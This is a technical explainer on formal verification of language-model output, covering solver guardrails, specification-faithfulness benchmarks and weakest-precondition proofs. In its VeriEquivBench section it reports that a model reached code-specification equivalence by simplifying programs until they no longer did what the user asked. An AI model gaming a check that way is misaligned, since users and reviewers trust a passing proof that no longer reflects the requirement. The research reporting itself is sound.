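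Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the chatbot's answer looks right. With credits the price before tax rises to $38.125, but 15 credits cost $9 and cover $15 of it. The visitor spends $32.125 before tax and about $35.34 after tax, which is within the budget. The solver returned SATISFIABLE, and the two situations it found differ in whether the visitor buys credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, both accepted the chatbot's answer. Those models are old, and a single example doesn't measure how often newer ones make the same mistake.

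### What "99% accuracy" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the launch announcement, promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company repeated the figure in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement defines accuracy. In the research paper's main experiment, the only score above 99% for the service is a quantity that An and colleagues call soundness:

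soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

In the test, the service judged 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies three times each, for 1,689 decisions. Language models had translated the policies, and nobody had corrected the translations. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them incorrect. Those 10 were 0.6% of all decisions, so soundness was 99.4%. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

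A system that approves nothing would score 100% on this soundness measure. The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, approving everything would score 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers that the system approves. They chose the soundness measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. For someone who has just received a VALID result, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was about one in 18.

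| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 976 | 89.2% |

In the last column, the service is less than two points ahead of a language model that reads the policy directly, and the language model approves nearly four times as many correct answers. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 of the 317 right ones. That trade makes sense when a wrong approval has serious consequences and a person can handle the rejected answers. The service can also list the policy rules behind each verdict for a reviewer to check, which the language model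 cannot do.

Correcting the rules by hand should reduce both kinds of error. After several hours of work on the airline policy, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The sample is small, and only about a third of the tests had been held back from the people revising the policy.

### Logical entailment and textual entailment

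In language processing research, one text entails another if a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. This relation is looser than logical entailment because readers bring background knowledge and conventions to a text. If a policy grants leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service, most readers would conclude that a colleague with six months' service is not eligible, because they assume that a rule about a benefit lists all the conditions for it. The claim that the colleague is eligible is therefore "contradicted" under the textual definition, but "undetermined" under the logical one.

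A language model may reasonably use unstated assumptions to judge a claim, but not when it is asked whether the claim follows from the stated premises alone. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares models with the Z3 solver on legal texts. The models often labelled a claim as entailed when the text left it open, apparently because they relied on such assumptions. Z3, working from a translation of the same text into logic, left many more claims undetermined. However, a claim can also be left undetermined because the translation dropped a premise.

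Asking a model both whether it can verify an answer and whether it can refute it brings it closer to the solver's method. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) does this with separate prompts, which reveal two cases that a single yes-or-no question hides. If the model can do neither, the answer is undetermined, and if it claims to do both, its replies conflict.

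A solver cannot entirely replace a language model, because one side of the comparison may exist only in English. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes solver feedback as rigorous but partial, while a model can assess a formula's whole meaning but cannot guarantee that the assessment is correct. How well a model judges a specification against its requirement depends partly on the input it is given.

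### Translating back without seeing the requirement

The obvious approach is to show a model the requirement and the specification and ask whether they agree. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, argue that this biases the model towards agreement. A model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. Their tool, also called claimcheck, splits the work between two models:

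1. The first model translates the specification into English. It never sees the requirement.
2. The second model, the judge, compares that English with the requirement. It never sees the specification.

In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The Dafny contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which keeps the front element and drops the last. The first model described the result as containing all elements except the last. The judge then only had to compare a sentence about removing the first element with one about removing the last.

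To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. Of these, 362 use Dafny contracts for textbook programs. The rest use theorem statements based on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. In total, 1,854 pairs are faithful and 1,380 are not. They made the unfaithful pairs by deliberately altering the specification, such as by negating a theorem or changing a constant, or in some Dafny pairs by altering the requirement instead. All 182 altered Dafny pairs still pass verification, so the verifier cannot detect them.

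If a benchmark is built by damaging good examples, a judge could do well by detecting which specifications were edited, without understanding any of them. The researchers therefore added 1,029 controls, which are edited specifications with unchanged meaning. One control replaces "P" with "true and P", and another swaps the two sides of an "if and only if". For each Dafny control, the verifier proved the new contract equivalent to the original under its preconditions. The verifier also had to fail to prove the postcondition false, since otherwise the equivalence would have been vacuous. Lean also proved each of its controls equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers argued once for each rewriting rule that it preserves meaning.

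The score is macro recall, the same measure as balanced accuracy in the HoarePrompt comparison. Here it is the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the translation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the judging and made the single calls.

| Macro recall (%) | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
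| Single call with list of harmless rewrites | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck's judge receives a list of rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged and of errors to look for. Giving the same list to the single call closes about 40% of the gap in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq and 54% in Dafny, so the fairer comparison is with the second row, where claimcheck's lead is 4.2 to 6.0 points.

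Most of that lead comes from accepting more of the faithful specifications. On Lean, claimcheck accepts about 87% of them, compared with about 71% for the single call with the list. But it rejects only 88.4% of unfaithful Lean statements, compared with 95.9% for the single call, so it lets through nearly three times as many. Its rejection rate for bad specifications is also lower on Isabelle and Rocq, by up to 3.3 points, and is higher only on Dafny, at 94.5% compared with 92.3%. A user who mainly wants to catch bad specifications might prefer the single call for theorem statements.

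Amster and colleagues then changed one part of the tool at a time:

- Without the back-translation, the judge compared the requirement with the specification directly and lost 2.8 to 6.0 points against the version whose judge sees both texts and the specification.
- When the first model could see the requirement, the score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of bad specifications caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which supports the argument that a translator who knows the requirement tends to repeat it.
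- Removing some of the benchmark's own rewrites from the judge's list cost at most 0.8 points, so the list was not working as an answer key.

The two-step method's advantage depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker judge, the method beat a plain single call by 18.6 to 25.2 points. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the comparison, it scored within a point of the single call with the list and was slightly behind on Lean and Dafny. Gemini's plain single call, at 91.4 to 94.8, also beat the full claimcheck pipeline with Sonnet 4.6 on every language except Dafny. A team with access to a strong judge may gain more from using it than from adding a step. These comparisons used the version in which the judge also sees the specification, so the better version might still help Gemini.

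The benchmark may be too easy to show differences between good methods. Simple negations make up 92% of the unfaithful statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a negated theorem is easy to spot. Every specification is also short enough to read at a glance. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that had the opposite result. On Lean statements written by a model and labelled by hand, the round trip had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the direct judge.

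### Giving the comparison to a solver

Another option is to turn the English back into logic so that a solver can make the comparison. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett formalise a passage of Texas law, translate the formula into English, formalise that English and check whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a further step identifies the faulty translation and tries to repair it.

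Agreement between the two formulas does not rule out a missing condition. If the first formula omits one, an accurate English translation will omit it too, and the second formula will match the first. claimcheck can catch the omission because its judge compares the English with the original requirement.

Equivalence can also be the wrong test, because any two provable theorems imply each other. A proof of either one can ignore the other, so "There are infinitely many primes" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) found in *SemantEq* that, under two of their four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of Lean statements that differed in meaning. They added an audit of how each proof works, which accepted none of the 104 pairs that differed in meaning and 81.1% of the 407 pairs that had the same meaning under the best prompt.

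In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) use a solver to decide every entailment between two formulas, and a language model only to decide whether formulas agree with the text. They also observe that a formula rarely has to match the requirement exactly. If a company enforces the formula, it only has to entail the requirement, so that nothing forbidden gets through, and if a customer relies on it, it only has to follow from the requirement, so that the customer assumes nothing the company did not promise.

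Take the requirement "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A model might propose three formulas:

- Every request uses mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides present certificates, and carries a signed token.
- Every request uses mutual TLS.
- Every request carries valid credentials of some kind.

The solver establishes that each formula entails the next. To find the weakest formula that is safe to enforce, the method starts from a strong one that entails the requirement and moves towards weaker ones. At each step, it asks the model whether the cases that only the weaker formula allows still satisfy the requirement. In the last step, these are cases in which every request has valid credentials but some request lacks mutual TLS. Only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through, because a mistaken "no" stops the search at a formula that is still safe, though stricter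 than necessary.

On 20 security properties that experts reviewed, this method always chose a formula that was safe to enforce. Taking the formula the model proposed most often was unsafe in five cases. Asking the same model one question about each whole formula, without the ordering, was also unsafe in five cases and rejected every formula in another six. The method's guarantee still depends on the model never giving a mistaken "yes". In another 152 cases, a different model flagged suspicious choices, and the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that three were unsafe. They checked only the flagged cases, so there may be more unsafe choices.

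### A solver inside the model's reasoning

In these systems a solver checks an answer after a model has written it, but a model can also call the solver while working out the answer. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write SMT-LIB programs, run them in Z3, read the results and revise the programs before answering. The system distinguishes the four outcomes above and adds a fifth, "unresolved", for time-outs and programs with errors.

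The training data comes from a teacher model that tries each problem several times without access to the answer. The researchers keep an attempt if it reaches the right answer and includes at least one successful solver run on a nontrivial program that reflects the problem's content. They fine-tune a smaller model on the kept attempts, then train it to prefer these to failed attempts and to attempts that reached the right answer with little support from the solver.

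The evaluation covered 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem. The untrained models also had access to Z3.

| Model size | Attempts correct, before → after | All four attempts correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% |

Training mainly made the smaller models more consistent. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 97% of the problems at least once in four tries. Training reduced its solver calls per attempt from 4.1 to 2.5 and the share of calls that ended in an error from 41% to 19%. The share that returned "unsatisfiable", the verdict that proves an entailment or a refutation, rose from 12% to 35%. But on five harder benchmarks held out from training, only 60% of the trained model's attempts were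 correct.

The researchers used those five benchmarks to test which parts of the training mattered. A model fine-tuned on full attempts answered 40.9% of the problems correctly all four times, compared with 12.6% for a model fine-tuned only on final answers, so the records of solver use clearly matter. Removing the check that programs were non-trivial and reflected the problem barely changed the result, lowering the rate to 40.3%.

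Those scores measure only final answers, so they might not show a benefit from that filter. Most of the 37 benchmarks offer a choice of answers, and a model can pick the right one after formalising the wrong problem. Ganguly and colleagues also measured the programs and found that the trained models represented more of each problem in logic. They treat this as a proxy because most of the tasks have no reference formula, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two first-order formulas are equivalent.

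## Testing whether a specification rules out wrong programs

One way to test a specification is to try it on input-output pairs that are already known to be correct or wrong. This gives two measures of its quality:

soundness = correct pairs accepted ÷ correct pairs tried

completeness = wrong pairs rejected ÷ wrong pairs tried

A specification with soundness below 1 is too strict, and one with completeness below 1 is too weak. A faithful specification scores 1 on both if the labels are correct.

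Nair and colleagues use a small example, in which the requirement is "given an integer x, return any integer greater than x". The test inputs are −1, 0 and 1. For each input, x + 1 and x + 2 are correct outputs, and x and x − 1 are wrong ones, so there are six correct pairs and six wrong ones. Counting them gives these scores:

| Postcondition | Correct pairs accepted | Soundness | Wrong pairs rejected | Completeness |
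|---|---|---|---|---|
| y > x | 6 of 6 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 1/2 |
| y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 1/2 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Always true | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Always false | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

If a program's output y must be greater than its input x, the specification y = x + 1 has low soundness because it rejects correct programs, such as one that returns x + 2. Any program proven to meet it is still correct. The specification y ≥ x has low completeness, and a program proven to meet it may wrongly return x itself. Completeness therefore indicates whether a proof could certify a wrong program.

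Neither fraction evaluates the precondition, which must be measured separately by the share of required inputs it accepts. The precondition x > 0 accepts one of the three inputs, while the postcondition y > x still scores 1 on both fractions.

For postconditions, *Verus-SpecGym* and *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) both use the two words the other way round, but their definitions differ for preconditions. A sound precondition admits no invalid input in *Verus-SpecGym*, whereas in *VERINA* it admits every valid input, because a program must then handle all of them to pass.

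### Choosing the wrong outputs

A completeness score depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. In the example, y ≥ x scores 1 if the only wrong output tried is x − 1, and 0 if the only one tried is x. A postcondition with a perfect score on all twelve pairs can still accept other wrong outputs. For instance, "y is neither x nor x − 1" scores 1 on both measures but accepts x − 2.

Verina's wrong outputs are altered versions of correct ones. One task is to remove the element at a given position from an array. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, counting from 0, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The reference postcondition has three clauses, and each wrong output breaks one of them:

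- [1, 2, 4] breaks "the result is one element shorter".
- [2, 2, 4, 5] breaks "elements before the position are unchanged".
- [1, 2, 4, 4] breaks "elements after the position move one place to the left".

If a model leaves out the third clause, its specification rejects only two of the three outputs. The same specification would score 1 if the tests did not include [1, 2, 4, 4].

Wrong outputs can also come from mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small deliberate fault each. A specification "kills" a mutant if it rejects the mutant's output for at least one input, and completeness is then the fraction of mutants killed. If the correct program returns x + 1, three mutants might return x − 1, x + 0 and x + x. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the postcondition y ≥ x kills x − 1 and x + x (which returns −2 for −1) but not x + 0. Its completeness is 2/3, whereas counting pairs gave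 1/2, so scores from different test methods are not comparable.

Mutation can also label correct outputs as wrong. Yang and colleagues label a mutant's input-output pair as wrong whenever the output differs from the original program's, which works if each input has only one correct output. But if the task is "return any integer greater than x" and the original program returns x + 1, this method would label x + 2 as wrong and penalise a faithful specification for accepting it.

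Verus-SpecGym takes many of its wrong outputs from people's real mistakes. Its tasks come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where competitors can "hack" each other's programs by submitting inputs they expect to break them. If the input is valid and the program answers wrongly, the input and the wrong answer become a wrong pair. If the site rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test for the precondition. These cases are harder than random alterations because the hacked programs had already passed the site's official tests.

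### Running the specification on the tests

A condition such as y > x is easy to evaluate once x and y have values. Other conditions contain phrases such as "for every integer" or "there is a list", which may cover infinitely many values, so a computer can't simply try them all.

Verina's evaluator first tries to prove a relation between the generated specification and a reference for all inputs and outputs. If it finds no proof, it substitutes the test values. Lean can often decide the resulting formula automatically; otherwise, the evaluator searches for a counterexample among generated values. The evaluator reports that the relation holds only if it has a proof, and that the relation fails only if it has a counterexample. If only the tests succeed, it reports that the relation "might hold".

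In 2025, the best model on Verina, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that passed on both measures for 52.3% of the 189 tasks, with one attempt at each. In October 2026, Nair and colleagues reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with four sets of prompts and tools:

| Set-up | Passed | Evaluator error | Unresolved | No score possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the CLEVER benchmark | 95 | 11 | 59 | 24 |
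| LeanAide, a tool that translates statements into Lean | 61 | 54 | 44 | 30 |
| One direct prompt | 29 | 127 | 9 | 24 |
| Verina's own prompts | 0 | 165 | 0 | 24 |

The best set-up passed on 95 of the 165 tasks that received a score, or 57.6%. The zero for Verina's own prompts is a measurement failure, because the evaluator did not reliably preserve the preconditions and postconditions the model had written. Across all four set-ups, 469 scored specifications did not pass, and the researchers confirmed no counterexample for any of them. The 57.6% is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate. It also can't be used to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 86.6% on Verina with VeriSpecGen's repair method.

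One of the failed tasks was to return a list in ascending order with its duplicates removed. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required a strictly ascending output with the same members as the input. For the input [5, 2, 2, 5], it rules out the wrong output [2, 2, 5]. But Lean could not find a procedure for deciding the formula, so the evaluator recorded zero for both measures. Taken literally, those scores would mean that the specification rejected every correct output and accepted every wrong one, which is strange enough to be a good reason to check the evaluator first.

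Verus-SpecGym reduces this problem by turning specifications into programs. Its evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test case. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the specification into a Rust function and runs it. A phrase such as "for every i from 0 to n − 1" can become a loop in that function.

The benchmark has 581 tasks. On average, each has 78 correct pairs, 55 wrong pairs, 80 valid inputs and 21 invalid ones. While writing a specification, the model can check it against three examples that it should accept, but it sees none that it should reject. The results, from May 2026, show how much difference the cases to reject make:

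| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The model leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 17.9 points when specifications are judged on acceptance alone, but by only 6.7 points when they must also reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The three open models often wrote specifications that did not compile, so their scores partly reflect difficulty with Verus.

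A model may write a weak specification even when it understands the task. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty specifications for 187 tasks in which each input had only one correct output. For 153 of these tasks (82%), it also wrote a Python program that passed the tests.

The tests also caught faults that GPT-5.3-Codex missed when it reviewed its own work. It approved 49 of 191 specifications that compiled but failed at least one test, though a different judge might do better.

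### Proving each test case

Yang and colleagues used proofs to decide each test because a Rocq specification may not be executable. Their 164 tasks come from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and average 756 correct input-output pairs each. To make ten wrong pairs per task, the researchers swapped operators such as + and −, changed constants, and had a model introduce subtler faults.

To limit failures caused by a weak prover, they used the best prover among their six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for every specification. The table gives the number of tasks out of 164 that reached each stage in the results from August 2026:

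| Model that wrote the specification | Compiles | First correct pair proved | All correct pairs proved, no wrong pair proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 (28.05%) |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 (15.24%) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 (14.63%) |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 (4.27%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 (1.83%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 (1.22%) |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are likely to understate what current models can do.

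The three best models produced 156 specifications that did not compile, and 45% of those had type errors, such as using a natural number where Rocq required an integer.

Most of the drop from proving the first correct pair to proving all of them may come from the prover rather than from bad specifications. With specifications written by experts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview proved the first pair for 124 tasks and all pairs for 50 of those, or 40%. With its own specifications, the share was 46%.

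The wrong pairs did not change the scores, because all 107 specifications that passed every correct pair also passed the tests with wrong pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the correct pairs already exclude most weak specifications, and that simple programs leave little room for a specification to be too loose. However, their method counts a wrong pair as rejected whenever the model fails to prove that the specification accepts it, so some weak specifications may have passed only because the model could not find that proof. Testing with wrong outputs and invalid inputs lowered every model's score in Verus-SpecGym, where the tasks were harder and the evaluator could run the specification.

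### Assertions inside the program

Mutants can also test assertions at intermediate points of a program. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a program that merges overlapping intervals, which requires sorting them by start point first. A faulty version sorts by end point, so it puts [10, 20] ahead of [1, 100]. An assertion after the sort that the start points are in ascending order catches the fault immediately. An assertion that the list's length is at least 0 also holds in the correct program, but it can't catch any fault.

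To measure an assertion's correctness, the researchers run the unaltered program and calculate the share of tests reaching the assertion in which it holds every time. Completeness is the share of mutants (altered versions of the program) that the assertion rejects. The researchers count only mutants that change a line before the assertion and still reach it, since the assertion can't detect a fault that comes later.

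They also discard mutants that pass every test, because these mutants may behave exactly like the original, in which case no correct assertion could reject them.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. Nearly 90% of its assertions were valid code, but they missed about three-quarters of the faults they could have caught. Le-Anh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on assertions that held in every run of the correct program and killed at least 90% of the relevant mutants. Correctness rose to 0.81 and completeness to 0.68. The evaluation used new problems and new mutants, so the model had not simply memorised the faults.

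### Proving equivalence to a reference

A proof can avoid the choice of wrong outputs altogether. If S is the generated specification and R is a trusted reference, the claim to prove is:

for all x and y: S(x, y) if and only if R(x, y).

One direction shows that S is sound relative to R, meaning that it accepts no pair that R rejects. The other shows that S is complete relative to R, meaning that it rejects no pair that R accepts. Both results hold for every possible pair.

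CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, uses this standard. The model must prove its specification equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove the program correct. Yang and colleagues cite an end-to-end success rate of 0.621%, or one task in 161. A score that low can't separate good models from bad ones, and it doesn't show whether the failures came from the specifications or the proofs.

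Equivalence proofs often fail even when the specifications agree. Yang and colleagues compared expert-written and model-written specifications on 29 tasks where both had passed all the tests. A model proved nine pairs equivalent. For three others it proved only one direction of the equivalence, and the researchers checked by hand that the two specifications in each pair had the same meaning. It proved neither direction for the remaining 17.

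The references can also be wrong. Nair and colleagues found a faulty one in CLEVER for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. It has this form:

if a = 0, then (result = 0, and if a ≠ 0 then 2 × result ÷ a = h).

The reference formula constrains the area only when a = 0, so it allows any result for other bases. With base 2 and height 3, it accepts 999 as well as the correct area, 3. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification that requires the area to be a × h ÷ 2, and no sound prover could show that it is equivalent to the faulty reference.

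Another CLEVER reference specification, for adding two integers, seems to have a similar fault. Nair and colleagues treat it as equivalent to "the program returns x + y" and blame the prover for not finding a proof. But the version they print requires only that there be some number r such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Choosing r = x + y always satisfies this, whatever the program returns. If the printed version is accurate, the two specifications are not equivalent, so there was no proof for the prover to find.

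Expert-written references in other benchmarks have faults too. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 programs with specifications from a Dafny collection. An earlier review had found faults in 10% of the specifications, and this one found another nine examples in which the specification was ambiguous or the code was wrong.

### Proving equivalence to the code

VeriEquivBench does without a reference by comparing the specification with the program that came with it. Dafny has to prove two claims:

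1. The program's output always satisfies the specification.
2. Any output that satisfies the specification is the output of the program.

Checking the first claim is ordinary verification. To check the second, the method introduces an arbitrary value, assumes it satisfies the specification, and uses Dafny to try to prove that the value equals the program's output.

Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, and its postcondition says only that the result is at least a. The program satisfies this, so the first proof succeeds. But for a = 1 and b = 5, the program returns 5, while 3 also satisfies the postcondition. The second proof therefore fails, which shows that the specification is too weak, and nobody had to think of testing 3.

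The second claim is too strict when a requirement allows several answers. For "return any integer greater than x", the faithful postcondition y > x fails because it allows x + 2 when the program returns x + 1. The postcondition y = x + 1 passes, although it is stricter than the requirement. A failure under this method therefore doesn't always mean the specification is weak.

Proving both claims doesn't show that the program meets the user's requirement, because the requirement appears in neither claim. If a user asks for the larger of two numbers, a model could write a program that returns the smaller one and a specification that describes the smaller one exactly. Dafny would prove both claims. A specification passes for the same reason if its writer was misled by a faulty program and copied all of its behaviour.

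Zeng and colleagues observed this risk in practice when they gave three 2025 models four attempts at each of a set of new, harder problems. GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent code and specification, at 2.65%. In many of those solutions, the model achieved equivalence by simplifying the program until it no longer did what the user had asked.

The researchers also check the requirement by adding a back-translation step, with Claude 4 as the judge. In actual use, they intend the user to be the judge instead.

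## Proving that generated code meets its specification

Most verifiers turn a program and its contract into proof obligations by working backwards from the postcondition. For each statement, they compute the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition that, if true before the statement runs, guarantees the postcondition. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the method in 1975. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} holds exactly when P implies wp(C, Q), the weakest precondition of code C for postcondition Q. This implication contains no code, so a solver or proof assistant can work on it directly. Dijkstra's definition also requires C to terminate, but here, as with Hoare triples, termination is a separate obligation.

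### Rules for each kind of statement

| Code | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := e | Q with e in place of x |
| A; B | wp(A, wp(B, Q)) |
| if b then A else B | wp(A, Q) if b is true, and wp(B, Q) if b is false |

For the assignment x := x + 1 and the postcondition x ≥ 1, the assignment rule gives the precondition x + 1 ≥ 1, which simplifies to x ≥ 0. For a sequence of statements, the verifier starts with the last statement and works backward, using each statement's precondition as the postcondition of the statement before it.

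For example, the conditional rule applies to the program "if a ≥ b then m := a else m := b", with the postcondition that m is at least a and at least b. If a ≥ b, the rule requires a ≥ a and a ≥ b. If a < b, it requires b ≥ a and b ≥ b. These requirements always hold in their respective cases, so the program needs no precondition.

A loop is harder because the verifier doesn't know how many passes to work back through. Somebody has to supply a loop invariant, I. For "while b do body", the verifier uses I as the precondition of the loop and adds two obligations:

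- If I and b are true, wp(body, I) is true, so each pass preserves the invariant.
- If I is true and b is false, Q is true.

The verifier's only information about the variables the loop changes comes from the invariant, so a poor invariant can make a correct loop unprovable.

### Integer division by repeated subtraction

The division program from Hoare's paper shows how the rules fit together:

```
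r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The precondition is x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which makes q the quotient and r the remainder. The invariant is x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. This leads to four obligations:

1. The invariant must be true on entry to the loop. Working backwards through the two assignments, the verifier replaces q with 0 and then r with x, which gives x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is always true, and x ≥ 0 is a premise.
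2. Each pass must preserve the invariant. Replacing q with q + 1 and then r with r − y gives x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0. The right-hand side of the equation simplifies to q·y + r, so the equation follows from the invariant. The inequality follows from the loop condition, r ≥ y.
3. The postcondition must be true on exit. The loop condition is then false, so r < y, and the invariant supplies the rest.
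4. The loop must end. Each pass reduces r by y, which is at least 1, and the invariant keeps r from falling below 0. The loop therefore makes at most x passes.

For x = 7 and y = 2, the values are:

| Passes completed | q | r | q·y + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The loop stops because 1 is less than 2, with quotient 3 and remainder 1.

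If the invariant were only r ≥ 0, it would still be true on entry and after every pass. But it would not contain x or q, so the verifier could not prove x = q·y + r on exit, even though the program is correct.

### Removing a premise

Without the premise x ≥ 0, the first obligation fails because nothing implies r ≥ 0 on entry. The program can then actually violate r ≥ 0. For example, if x = −3 and y = 2, the loop never runs and the program returns quotient 0 and remainder −3. Hoare's proof needed no precondition because its postcondition did not require the remainder to be non-negative.

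Without the premise y > 0, the first three obligations still hold because none of them uses it, so the result is correct whenever the loop ends. However, the termination proof fails, and the loop runs forever if y is zero or negative. For x = 7 and y = −2, r grows to 9, then 11, and so on.

### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus, Frama-C and SPARK (a verifiable subset of Ada) send their proof obligations to SMT solvers. The model often has to help with the proof, but it doesn't write all of it. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, describes this help as ghost code, meaning instructions that guide the prover and have no effect when the program runs. In Lean, the model instead writes tactics, commands that build the proof step by step, and the kernel checks the result.

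The second obligation of the division program shows the difference. It contains q·y, a product of two variables, and no algorithm can decide every integer formula with such products, so an SMT solver has to rely on heuristics that may fail. If they fail, a model working in Dafny can add an assertion that (q + 1)·y equals q·y + y. A model working in Lean can call a tactic that does the algebra.

Before language models, experts wrote such proofs by hand. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann argues that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. However, an error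 in the checker could let an invalid proof through.

### What a timeout means

A prover's timeout doesn't show whether a claim is true or false. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function that adds the number stored at address b to the number stored at address a. The contract that a model wrote for this function also stated that the number at b would not change. Frama-C proved four of the five obligations and timed out on this one after 10 seconds. The claim can be false because nothing in the program prevented a and b from being the same address.

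In another of their examples, which doubles the elements of an array, the proof timed out because information was missing. The annotations did not list the loop's index among the variables the loop changes, and the contract did not limit the elements to values that can be doubled without overflow. Once both were added, Frama-C proved every obligation. In the cell-counting problem that Wang and colleagues studied, nothing was missing or false, but the proof needed an induction that the solvers don't attempt.

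*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026), a study of machine-checked fixes for real bugs, observes that SMT-based verifiers are faster than Lean. After a timeout, a model can add a lemma or an intermediate assertion and run the solver again, so the paper's claim that these verifiers offer no recourse is a little too strong. In Lean, though, the model can write out the missing steps itself.

### The repair loop

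Most systems that generate verified code work in a loop:

1. The model receives a specification and writes the code, the loop invariants and any lemmas.
2. The verifier returns the obligations it could not prove, with the kind and location of each.
3. The model decides whether the code or the annotations are at fault, and revises them.
4. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the program or the model has used up its attempts.

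The third step is the difficult one because the verifier can give the same message whether the code is wrong or the invariant is too weak. If it can't prove x = q·y + r for the division program, running the program on an input such as 7 and 2 is a quick way to look for a fault in the code.

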